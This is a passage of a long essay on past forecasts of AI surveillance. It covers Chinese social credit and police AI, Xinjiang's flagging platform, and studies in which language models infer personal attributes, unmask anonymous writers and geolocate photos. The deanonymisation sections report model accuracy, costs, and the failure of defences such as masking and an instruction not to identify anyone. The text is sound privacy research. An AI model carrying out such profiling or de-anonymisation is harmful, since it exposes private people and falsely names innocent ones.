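China publishes no comprehensive total either. An official magazine boasted of 20 million cameras in 2017, about a ninth of IHS Markit's figure for 2016, so the police probably ran only a minority of China's cameras. Ryan and colleagues cite a recent report that puts Skynet alone at 600 million cameras, which is suspiciously close to the old forecast for all cameras in China.

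### The score that never came

In a speech at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, on 4 October 2018, US Vice President Mike Pence said China's rulers aimed to implement by 2020 "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life", which he called the "social credit score" (quoted in The Tibet Post's *US Vice President warns world about China's true nature, bravely raises Tibet*). Similar claims spread in Europe. In *China's social credit score*, Brussee quotes statements from parliamentary debates and online commentary, including one that anyone whose score fell to 950 would face re-education.

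The 2014 plan did set 2020 as its target date, but for a different system. Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese law, explained within weeks of the speech that the plan aimed to make people and companies obey laws, honour contracts and pay their debts, in an economy full of fraud and counterfeit goods (Horsley, in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*). Agencies were to share records of violations and publish blacklists of serious offenders. The plan's slogan was that anyone who broke the rules in one place would face restrictions everywhere.

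The blacklists were real and could be harsh. The largest covers people who have not obeyed a court judgment, usually to pay a debt, and had about nine million names by 2024, or roughly 0.6% of the population. People on some lists can't buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. Horsley described a student who was wrongly denied a university place because his father had not repaid a bank loan. Courts blacklisted some companies over unpaid fines of just 500 yuan (about $70), according to The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*

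*Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a research brief from Stanford University's SCCEI, says that 19 of about 330 cities scored their residents. It describes the widest scheme, in a city of a million people that the researchers call Meritown. Every adult started with 1,000 points, and 389 rules added or subtracted them. Residents lost 10 points for refusing to wear a mask during the pandemic and 50 for abusing a family member. They could earn back 50 points with 300 hours of volunteering. Those with the top grade got discounts on heating bills, and police monitored those with the bottom grade. Many of the most severe political penalties were for petitioning the local government, which is legal. Neighbourhood and village staff reported much of the behaviour, so the scheme relied on people more than on AI.

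Foreign reporters combined these schemes with a private one. Sesame Credit, launched in 2015 by Ant Financial, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, gave customers a three-digit score based partly on their shopping and their friends' scores. An executive suggested that someone buying beer might look less trustworthy than someone buying nappies. The scheme was voluntary, and the central bank refused to license it for official credit reporting. The reporters' accounts took the national reach and the 2020 deadline from the government's plan, the travel bans from the blacklists, the penalties for bad manners from the city pilots, and the score and shopping data from Ant. Translation made the schemes easier to confuse. Horsley notes that the Chinese term for credit reporting is often translated as "credit scoring", and that the "social credit codes" given to every company are only registration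 numbers.

The plan's vagueness also contributed, since none of its documents defined social credit. When researchers asked local officials in 2019 what it meant, one replied, "Is it possible that you scholars can tell me?"

Chinese lawyers objected to the social credit pilots, and the government restricted what the pilots could do. In 2019 the economic planning body allowed local governments to use points for rewards but not penalties. At the end of 2020, the year the universal score was supposed to arrive, the central government limited blacklisting to serious violations and told local governments to comply or lose their pilots. Rongcheng, the best-known scoring city, made its scheme voluntary, and German journalists who visited in 2024 found that residents no longer cared about points.

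Later developments have mostly concerned companies. A March 2025 guideline called for a credit system covering all types of entities, including individuals, but barred the use of private and non-credit information in evaluations, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. A national standard for a comprehensive score for businesses took effect in June 2025 (Zumholz 2025, *Comprehensive Score*). The government published a draft social credit law in 2022, but it had not passed by January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*.

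The Western forecast overshot badly. The 2014 plan did not include a score for every citizen, so the forecast was wrong even if Pence was describing an aim. China's own forecast also overshot, since ministries in 2024 were still failing to share data that the plan had expected them to share by 2020. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) reports a Chinese legal scholar's warning that adding AI to social credit could turn it into mass surveillance. Software could take over the work of Meritown's neighbourhood staff, but the ministries would first have to share their records.

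### Gartner's 40%

In October 2019 Gartner predicted that by 2023 an "Internet of Behavior" would track individuals' activities digitally "to influence benefit and service eligibility for 40% of people worldwide". It said organisations were starting to use face recognition, location tracking and big data to link behaviour to actions such as buying a train ticket.

Forty per cent of the world's population is about 3.2 billion people. Even if everyone in China had lived under such a system, that would have been only about 18% of the world, and the roughly ten million people on Chinese blacklists are about 0.1%. If the forecast meant tracking people with cameras and location data, it was far too high.

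But Gartner's own Western example was property and casualty insurance priced on behaviour. If that counts, a bank's credit file may count too, since it records what people do and affects whether they can borrow. A large share of the world's population would then have qualified already in 2019, and the forecast would have implied little change. Gartner gave no starting figure that would rule out either the broad or the narrow reading, so the forecast can't be scored.

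### What the police do with newer AI

Chinese police are now trying to use AI to connect records that their offices never managed to combine. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study for the research institute RAND, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) call this a workaround, because China's leaders centralised authority over internal security but left a fragmented bureaucracy to carry it out. They add that the effort may create new weaknesses.

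In February 2025 Hangzhou said that its "city brain", a control centre that combines data from cameras and city services, had added the language model DeepSeek-R1 to help process data. Many police bureaus made similar announcements that year. One in Gansu province said that its platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle characteristics to help decide where to send officers. Ryan and colleagues judged in December 2025 that such uses were still at an early stage, and warned that vendors and officials have reasons to exaggerate. By February 2026 institutions across China had proposed systems that would feed camera footage, social media posts and social services reports into AI models to predict incidents, according to China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026). Because many of these are patents and proposals, they mainly show what the police want.

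Beijing Review's *AI-empowered safety* (2026) gives the much more positive official account, calling AI a main driver of growing safety and reporting that criminal cases fell by 12.8% in 2025. A single year's figure, with no comparison to places that used less AI, isn't enough to tell whether AI caused the fall.

Some sellers have also revived the forecasts about reading minds. At a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026, firms showed cameras that they said could measure suspects' vital signs and "core motivation" (Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*). Testers can check a camera's pulse reading against a finger clip, but they have no reliable record of a suspect's motives to check the second claim against. One prison in Guangzhou already uses a face recognition roll call that flags prisoners who seem angry and sends them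 to a psychologist, although people scowl only about a quarter of the time when they are angry.

Basic identity checks have probably given the state more control than these surveillance systems. The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* reports that people must show national IDs to buy anything from SIM cards to tickets for stand-up comedy. Rules on a new national digital identity system are likely to erode what remains of online anonymity, according to Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China* (2026). During the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, police traced and visited even demonstrators who had covered their faces, which suggests that police also used phone data or other records.

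### Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live, surveillance went much further than official plans had suggested. The stated aims of the 2015 camera plan were to fight crime, ease traffic and improve public services. Few people published forecasts about Xinjiang in particular, but anyone who relied on those aims underestimated how far surveillance there would go.

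Police in Xinjiang used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a program that combined records about each person and flagged those it rated as threatening. Human Rights Watch found in 2019 that the warning signs included returning from abroad, seldom using the front door and not socialising with neighbours. Police sent some flagged people to political education camps. Early versions of the program misidentified some people and wrongly rated others as high risk, yet the authorities ordered officers to follow it without question. A database leaked in 2019 held the names, workplaces and constantly updated locations of more than 2.5 million people in the region, about a tenth of its population, with notes on visits to places such as mosques.

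A rule that flags people for avoiding the front door will mostly flag harmless people, but it did enormous damage because officers could detain anyone it flagged. The damage did not depend on the accurate prediction that vendors were promising, so a forecaster who asked only whether the software would work would have missed it. Pence wrongly predicted a social credit score, but in the same speech he gave a better warning when he said that China had imprisoned as many as a million Uyghurs in camps.

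The most intrusive methods later spread from Xinjiang to other parts of China, according to Ryan and colleagues. The government is also developing language models to monitor what people say in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because commercial models handle these languages too poorly. Since July 2026, a law on "ethnic unity" has required schools to teach mainly in Mandarin and forbidden parents to teach their children ideas that harm unity. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that only AI could supply the labour needed to enforce a law that reaches so far into private life.

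## Did forecasters foresee what language models can infer about people?

Few forecasters of the 2010s anticipated software like the models the Chinese government is developing to monitor Uyghur and Tibetan speech. Privacy researchers did expect anonymity to weaken, but they expected specialists to weaken it, using structured data and programs built for one task. Today anyone can ask a general-purpose language model who probably wrote a comment or where somebody took a photograph, and often get the right answer.

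### Film ratings and blog posts

The best-known early warning came in 2008 from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov. Netflix had published about 100 million film ratings by 480,000 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov found that eight of a subscriber's ratings, with rough dates, were enough to pick out that person's record 99% of the time, even if two of them were wrong. They then matched a few records to public reviews on the film site IMDb.

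Their method needed a table of films, scores and dates, and could not use a rambling forum post about a film. In 2009 the law professor Paul Ohm made a broader forecast based on such cases. He argued that re-identification would keep getting easier, because every new public record gives an attacker more to match against.

In 2012 Narayanan and six colleagues tested whether software could identify the author of an anonymous text by its style. The software measured features such as how often a blogger used common words and punctuation marks, and compared the text with 100,000 blogs. It ranked the right blog first about 20% of the time. When it answered only if it was confident, more than 80% of its answers were right, but it identified only about half as many authors. An attacker still had to collect writing by every candidate and train a classifier on it.

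### One remark, clue by clue

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large amount of text. People's writing varies with traits such as their job and where they live, so predicting it well requires learning some of these patterns. The model therefore doesn't need separate training to guess someone's age or job.

Suppose someone posts this comment: "Marking mocks till midnight again. Nearly missed the last tram because of the match, and this year's lot were born the year I qualified."

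"Mocks" are practice exams that British and Irish pupils sit at about 16 or 18, and the person marking them is probably a secondary school teacher. Few British cities have trams. Edinburgh does, but Scottish schools usually call practice exams "prelims". A match that fills the trams suggests a line past a big football ground, which fits Manchester best, with Nottingham, Sheffield and Birmingham as alternatives. The pupils are between 15 and 18, and teachers usually qualify at 22 or 23, so the writer is probably between 37 and 41. (Someone who changed career and qualified at 35 would be over 50, and the guess would be badly wrong.)

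None of these details is a name, but together they quickly reduce the number of people who could match. England has over 200,000 secondary teachers. About 5% of them, or 10,000, would be in Greater Manchester, and perhaps one in seven, about 1,400, would be the right age. If other comments show that the person teaches physics, as roughly 3% do, about 40 people remain. If they also mention having twins, as perhaps 2% do, about one person remains.

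### Cheaper than investigators

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested how well nine language models could infer eight personal attributes, including age, sex, location, job and income, from real Reddit comments. The sample was 5,814 comments that 520 users had posted between 2012 and early 2016. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most accurate. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%).

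"Right" here means that GPT-4 agreed with the researchers, who had read the same comments and recorded their own conclusions. They also searched the web and saw which forum each comment came from, but had no independent record of the truth. When two of them labelled the same profiles, they agreed on about 90% of the attributes, so GPT-4 agreed with them nearly as often as they agreed with each other. The figure covers only attributes that a reader could infer with some confidence, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible ones. The researchers had also chosen forums where people were likely to reveal these attributes.

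GPT-4's speed and low cost matter more than its accuracy. The researchers spent about 112 hours on the labels, which they valued at roughly $2,250. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20. At those rates, human readers would need about 120 working years and $4.3 million to profile a million people, while GPT-4 would need about five weeks and $38,000.

In 2018, the best entry in a contest to identify the sex of English-speaking Twitter users was right 82.2% of the time after training on 3,000 labelled users. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a similar but not identical set of users, with no training for the task, and it was right 90.2% of the time. The comparison suggests why forecasters who followed specialised software did not foresee what language models could infer.

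### From a profile to a name

Models newer than GPT-4 can name people as well as guess their attributes. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to a language model that could search the web. The model correctly named 226 users (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

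Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people, who had not been trying to hide, were probably easier to find than most users of pseudonyms. This affects their comparison with the 2008 Netflix method less, because both methods were tested on the same people. The task was to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their Hacker News accounts among about 89,000 users. At a setting where 99% of the answers were right, the language models found 45.1% of the accounts, and an adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1%.

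Language models have even outperformed the older approach on the data it was designed for. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix attack with as little information as possible about each subscriber. Their AI agents recovered 79.2% of the identities, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method.

### Recognising a writer from a single text

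By late 2026 a model could sometimes name an author without searching. The journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column into several chatbots and asked who had written it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named her, according to Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI*. ChatGPT and Gemini named two other well-known bloggers. Piper pointed out that much of her writing is online and that the text was clearly a political column, which narrowed the list of likely authors.

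Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested this in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), using 15,136 anonymous peer reviews written for a machine learning conference in 2020. The conference never published the reviews or said who wrote them. Claude Fable 5.2, with no web access and no list of candidates, named the right reviewer 55% of the time. It also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, nearly twice the share that Claude Opus 5.5 had identified less than two months earlier.

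The risk varies widely. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 79% of comments in a forum about the C++ programming language but only 13% in one about anthropology. Opus 5.5 did not identify the writer of any of 91 stories by people whose names it rated as unfamiliar. People who have published under their own names for years are easy to recognise. Those who have published little are still fairly safe from this method, but not from a model that can search the web for the facts they mention.

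People also reveal themselves to chatbots. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), researchers tried to link anonymised conversations to the people who wrote them. They matched at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of people using a coding assistant, but for only about 10% of people using a general chatbot. The test was set to accept 10% of false matches, so a single match would be weak evidence of who wrote a conversation.

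### Where somebody took a photograph

A similar change happened with photographs. Google's *PlaNet* (2016) divided the Earth's surface into thousands of cells and trained a neural network on millions of photographs with known locations. It then estimated the probability that a new picture was taken in each cell, so a beach might get a high probability for southern California and smaller ones for Mexico and the Mediterranean. It did better than people in a small test with street scenes, but it placed only 3.6% of ordinary Flickr photographs within about a kilometre of the right location, and 10.1% within 25 kilometres.

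General models that accept pictures as well as text caught up with specialized systems such as PlaNet, though an obvious forecast in 2016 would have been that progress would come from more geotagged photographs and better versions of PlaNet. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 of these general models in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*. The models did poorly on generic street images but reached 61% accuracy on pictures like those people post on social media, which are the ones a stalker would have.

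Flaws in the tests hid how far the general models had come. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found in *Where or Who?* (2026) that in four of five standard tests, between 56% and 98% of the pictures came from photographers whose other pictures were in the collections that specialised programs learn from or search. A program could locate a picture by matching it to the same photographer's other work, a form of confounding also found in the dating-site studies of faces. When Jiang and colleagues removed the overlap from one test, the specialised program that had come top named the right country 47% of the time, down from 73%. Two general models that had not used the collections, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, moved into first and second place.

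### Wrong names and remembered answers

Naming the wrong person can do more harm than giving no answer. If the Hacker News software made errors at the same rate on a million users, it would link about 74,000 of them to the wrong person. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) examined cases in which a model's web searches had found the right person but the model chose somebody else. In 82% of these cases, the model named a specific innocent person.

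The best models' stated confidence now helps show which of their answers are reliable. Desai and colleagues found that when Fable 5.2 put its confidence at 25% or more, as it did for a quarter of its answers, it was right 87% of the time. It was therefore poorly calibrated, but underconfident. Only 0.3% of its answers were wrong with a stated confidence of at least 80%, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The DeepSeek model was the least accurate of the five tested but had the highest average confidence. A police officer or employer who used it would get many wrong names stated with high confidence.

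Models may also have seen the answers during training. Staab and colleagues tested whether models could complete the Reddit comments word for word and found that they almost never could, apart from well-known jokes, web addresses and the like. Lermen and colleagues suspect that Hacker News and Reddit are in most training data, but they found that letting models reason for longer improved the results, which memory alone would not explain. The 2020 reviews are the best evidence against memorisation because nobody had published them, so Fable 5.2 must have recognised the reviewers from their other writing.

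Memorized training data probably matters more in Wen and Li's study. They used a language model to write 822 interviews based on public facts about real people who had held question-and-answer sessions about themselves on Reddit. Three downloadable models identified 15% to 28% of these people without web search. Wen and Li blocked the Reddit sessions from the search results, but could not remove them from what the models had already learned.

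### How well the defences hold up

The usual defence is to delete names, places and dates. In 2023 Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial anonymiser, but GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell only from 86% to 55%, because local slang and mentions of habits remained.

Wen and Li compared stronger defences on 143 interviews, each of which at least one model had already solved.

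| Defence | Average accuracy of 12 set-ups |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Mask names and places | 62% |
| Mask them and paraphrase the text | 46% |
| Remove phrases that a trained model marks as revealing | 35% |
| Replace facts with plausible false ones | 34% |
| Instruct the model not to identify anyone | 22% |

False facts work fairly well but can make an interview useless for research, and some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. The instruction at the bottom of the table has a more basic weakness, because anyone who wants to identify a person can leave it out. Even when included, it did not fully work. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it.

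A result from medicine is more hopeful. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier (2026) describes a study he co-wrote that combined up to 15 programs for finding identifying details in German hospital texts, and concludes that replacing those details has become "very safe". Both results can be true, because a discharge letter identifies a patient mainly through names, dates and addresses, which software can find and replace, and few patients post their scan results online, whereas an interview about someone's career describes things that are already on the web.

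Providers could also train their models to refuse. In 2023 Meta's models refused none of Staab's requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals may have been reactions to sensitive subjects such as domestic violence. Refusals were still rare in tests by Desai and colleagues in late 2026. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can block such work, because it consists of steps, such as summarising and searching, that look harmless on their own. Deleting old posts doesn't help against models already trained on them.

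### Who came close

The closest forecasts of the 2010s were about the cost of surveillance, not language. In 2012 the US Supreme Court ruled on a case in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", because following someone for weeks took too many officers. Two years later the privacy advocates Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani calculated the cost of different ways of tracking people, and proposed that courts treat a steep fall in cost as a threat to privacy in itself.

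*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report by 26 researchers, came even closer. It warned that AI would take over tasks that had needed human labour, including analysing mass surveillance data, and would improve the analysis of people's moods and beliefs. The report considered technology plausible within five years, and GPT-4 came out five years and one month later. In a 2019 warning for the American Civil Liberties Union, Jay Stanley made a similar point about video footage that nobody had time to watch.

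Several people foresaw that software would free monitoring from the limits of human labour, so the common claim that nobody saw this coming is only half right. The 2018 report was about right on the timing, although it gave no scorable figure for cost or accuracy. But forecasters underestimated how general the tools would be. They expected a separate one for each kind of data, which would have kept the most powerful tools with governments and large companies for longer. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict what the state would be able to do and still miss that a jealous ex-partner would be able to do it too.

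### The dispute over domestic surveillance

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic went to court in a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic permitted military use but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without a human decision, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and labeled the company a security risk. A $200 million contract collapsed, and a federal judge called the government's treatment of the company retaliation. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, reported that emails released by the court between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael showed that they were arguing over limits on use, not access to the models.

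"Lawful" is a weak limit here because American officials generally don't need a warrant to read what people post in public, and the law developed when no agency could read all of it. However, the dispute was about what the Pentagon might do, and does not prove that it has used a language model to monitor Americans.

Anthropic's restriction also binds only Anthropic. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported, from records that The Intercept sued to obtain, that the military also works closely with OpenAI, Google and xAI. An agency that wanted no supplier's conditions could download a model. Two of the five most accurate set-ups in Wen and Li's tests, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were models that anyone can run on their own machines.

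## How does this record compare with other technology forecasts, and what method would have done better?

Technology forecasts have a more mixed record than the large misses over emotion chips and missing people might suggest. Researchers who checked more than a thousand old predictions found that between one in seven and three in four came true, depending on the sample and how strictly they scored it.

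### How researchers scored old forecasts

The most systematic work came from the Tauri Group, an American consultancy that later became Bryce. Its analysts collected technology forecasts for the US Defense Department and checked whether they came true. They counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted year. For example, a 1990 forecast that a technology would arrive in 2000 was successful if the technology arrived between 1997 and 2003.

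*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared nine features of about 300 forecasts. Only the method and how far ahead the forecaster was looking affected accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while people who extrapolated measured trends were best at predicting when. In a larger version of the project, with 1,055 checked forecasts, forecasts based on numerical trends and those with short horizons were also more accurate, according to *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (New Space Economy, 2026).

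Carie Mullins, a member of the same team, then studied forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects such as population and the economy as well as technology. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers 435 forecasts from 16 documents, including *Limits to Growth* (1972). About 35% succeeded, compared with the 21% that Mullins calculated for random guessing. Looking further ahead made no clear difference to accuracy this time, perhaps partly because the scoring rule gives a 30-year forecast an 18-year window.

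Among the methods with reasonable sample sizes, trend extrapolation did best, succeeding 49% of the time, and asking experts did worst, at 17%. But this ranking depends on very few documents. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, and one NASA report supplied half of the successful trend forecasts. Without that report, trend extrapolation would have succeeded about 37% of the time, no better than computer models.

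Two of Mullins's conclusions go further than the data. Mullins concludes that every method beats guessing, but the statistical test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing. Passing it is not evidence that a method was better, and the experts' 17% was below the guessing rate. Mullins also concludes that forecasters are as likely to be too early as too late, but could measure lateness only for the 236 of 423 forecasts in that analysis whose events had happened. The average therefore leaves out forecasts of things that never arrive, such as a fridge that reads its owner's mood.

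Kott and Perconti (2018), of the US Army Research Laboratory, reported much better results in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a novel. Between four and ten senior Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. A forecast scored 1 if the technology had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally, anywhere in the world.

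Under this generous rule, a 2010 forecast that "software will read emotions from faces" could have earned full marks as soon as Affectiva put its product on sale, whether or not the product could identify emotions correctly. But Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, which should have made the forecasts easier to refute, so leniency alone doesn't explain the high score.

The results of older studies fall between these. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) reviewed half a century of predictions by Americans.

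| Study | Forecasts | Counted as right if | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Predictions from 1890–1940 | They had come true or were doing so | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations for 1967–2000 | They arrived in time | Under half |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 on technology | The event fell within the 30% window | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, at least ten years ahead | The event fell within the 30% window | 35% |
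| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology | The technology existed by 2020 | 76% |

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, and two of the other studies had similar results. In Albright's review, about 80% of forecasts about computers and communications were right. In the military sample, forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright's explanation was that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

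That suggests forecasts about AI surveillance should have been good, and for recognition they roughly were, although most extrapolations were too cautious. But the military forecasts about sensing concerned things like drones that relay pictures and radar that detects objects through leaves, none of which required inferring what a person felt or intended.

Wise also found that people predicted technology's effects less accurately than the technology itself. Gartner's forecast about missing people failed in this way, during the years when face recognition was improving fastest.

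None of these studies counts the developments that forecasters failed to predict, a large gap that Kott and Perconti acknowledge. Researchers of the 2010s therefore lose nothing for failing to foresee that a chatbot could identify the author of an anonymous review. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that commissioned Mullins's study, found that such studies all shared many limitations. He considered scoring old forecasts himself but decided that the results would not be worth the effort.

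### Recent AI forecasts were mostly too low

Forecasts about emotion chips overestimated progress, but recent forecasts about AI in general have mostly underestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

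In August 2025 Todd forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, though formal validation could take several years. He had forecast a 7% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027, so his Brier score on that question would be 0.86 if the solution holds up.

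"Almost everyone" is too strong for forecasts only a year ahead. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but fairly close on most of the other benchmarks. Todd has also argued since early 2025 that human-level AI could well arrive by 2030, so he would expect to find underestimation, though anyone can check his figures.

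The advantage of expertise also varies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the answers 169 people gave in 2022 to 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated steady progress on a logarithmic scale, where going from 2% to 4% is the same step as going from 10% to 20%. Both mistakes would have misled someone forecasting face recognition in 2014, just before its accuracy jumped.

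Inference forecasts went wrong in the other direction largely because the software's input could lack the information it needed. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a better model can get closer to a perfect score. A photograph of an angry man who isn't scowling may contain no sign of his anger, in which case more computing power won't help. Forecasters who had watched software learn to recognize faces and speech assumed it would learn to recognize feelings and intentions in the same way.

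The forecasters also differed. Todd mostly scored panels and surveys, whose members gave numerical forecasts on questions other people had chosen. Many of the best-known inference forecasts came from people selling the product, and journalists picked the most striking ones to report. Today's AI company leaders also have something to sell, but their timing has been much better. With the same allowance as their promises, up to three times the stated period, el Kaliouby's "five years" would run until 2030, but phones are not visibly closer to reading moods than they were in 2015.

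Todd's review matches the surveillance record in one respect. AI's capabilities exceeded forecasts, but its consequences did not. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by 2026, and Todd judges that they were right.

### Narayanan's three categories

Arvind Narayanan, one of the two researchers who re-identified Netflix subscribers in 2008, came closest to forecasting this whole pattern. In his 2019 talk *How to recognize AI snake oil*, he divided uses of AI into perception, automated judgement and the prediction of social outcomes, and expected each to have its own limits.

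Perception included face recognition, speech transcription and diagnosis from medical scans. Narayanan said that progress was fast because these tasks have ground truth, and that he was comfortable predicting much more accurate face recognition. "That's exactly why we should worry", he added. Both points have held up. Later tests found fewer errors, and immigration agents now use phones to identify people in the street.

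Automated judgement covered tasks such as filtering spam, grading essays and detecting hate speech. He said software was far from perfect at these tasks but improving, and would never be perfect because reasonable people disagree about the right answer. The tests of language models on Reddit comments illustrate this limit, because GPT-4 already agreed with the researchers nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

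Narayanan made a testable claim about predicting social outcomes such as crime, job performance and terrorism. He said that AI was "not substantially better than manual scoring using just a few features". His evidence included the Fragile Families contest and COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS used 137 facts about each person and was right 65% of the time, while a formula using only age and the number of previous offences was right 67% of the time.

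The claim has held up so far. The later study of 484 outcomes for the Fragile Families children supports it. The Dutch contest on births is the best evidence against it, since the strongest model clearly beat a model with one survey question. A few more questions might have closed that gap, and Narayanan did not define "substantially", so he could reasonably argue that the result does not refute his claim.

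His categories have blurred, mainly because of language models. Guessing a stranger's age and city from a forum comment has a right answer, as perception tasks do, but takes the kind of reasoning he classed as judgement. He listed no task like it, and this was the most important gap in the talk, because a reader could have concluded that software would either recognise people or fail to learn much about them.

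Some products combine all three. Software that scores recorded job interviews transcribes the speech, judges the answers, and predicts who will do well in the job. Language models have greatly improved the first two steps, which can make the prediction look more accurate than anyone has shown it to be. Narayanan called one firm's assessment of 30-second videos "an elaborate random number generator". In a later talk that The Singju Post transcribed, he described a journalist who digitally added a bookshelf behind a candidate and got a very different score.

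That experiment is stronger evidence than he had in 2019, but it shows only that one tool was unreliable. According to a quote in Semafor's 2023 article *The Princeton researchers calling out AI snake oil*, better evidence was lacking because companies did not publish their data and researchers had no access to the tools. He has kept his distinction since, and Fortune reported that he considers AI potentially transformative for office work but still doubts systems that predict what people will do.

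### Three questions, tried on two old forecasts

Narayanan's test of ground truth can be combined with the lesson about trends from the retrospective studies and the lack of independent evidence on hiring tools. A forecaster in the 2010s could have asked three questions:

1. Is there ground truth? If there isn't, assume that the claimed ability will not become reliable.
2. Has anyone measured the errors on comparable tests for several years? If so, extend the trend on a logarithmic scale. If not, forecast no change.
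3. Has anyone independent tested it in the field? If not, apply the forecast only to laboratory conditions.

The table applies them to searches of portrait photographs as of 2014 and to el Kaliouby's May 2015 forecast that all devices would have an emotion chip in five years.

| | Portrait search, 2014 | Emotion chips, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Yes, the tester knew who was in each picture | No, only onlookers' labels and people's own reports |
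| Error trend | Yes, errors had halved about every two years since 1993 | None for what people felt |
| Independent field test | Partly, on real police and visa photographs but not in the street | No, and auditors had found no scientific basis for a similar airport programme |
| Resulting forecast | About 1% of searches fail in 2018 | No emotion chips in ordinary devices by 2020 |
| What happened | 0.2% failed | There were none |

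A forecaster who asked these questions would have been right about emotion chips and too pessimistic about portraits, though less pessimistic than one who simply extrapolated from the previous four years. The forecaster would also have had reason not to apply the portrait result to street cameras, which had done badly in the Mainz experiment.

This success proves very little, because the questions were written after the outcomes were known. Even if a question is irrelevant and its answers are random, they will separate one success from one failure half the time, provided the analyst may decide afterwards whether "yes" is good or bad. With ten cases the chance falls to one in 512, but an analyst who tries 100 such questions still has an 18% chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly. The two cases here are also among the clearest in the record.

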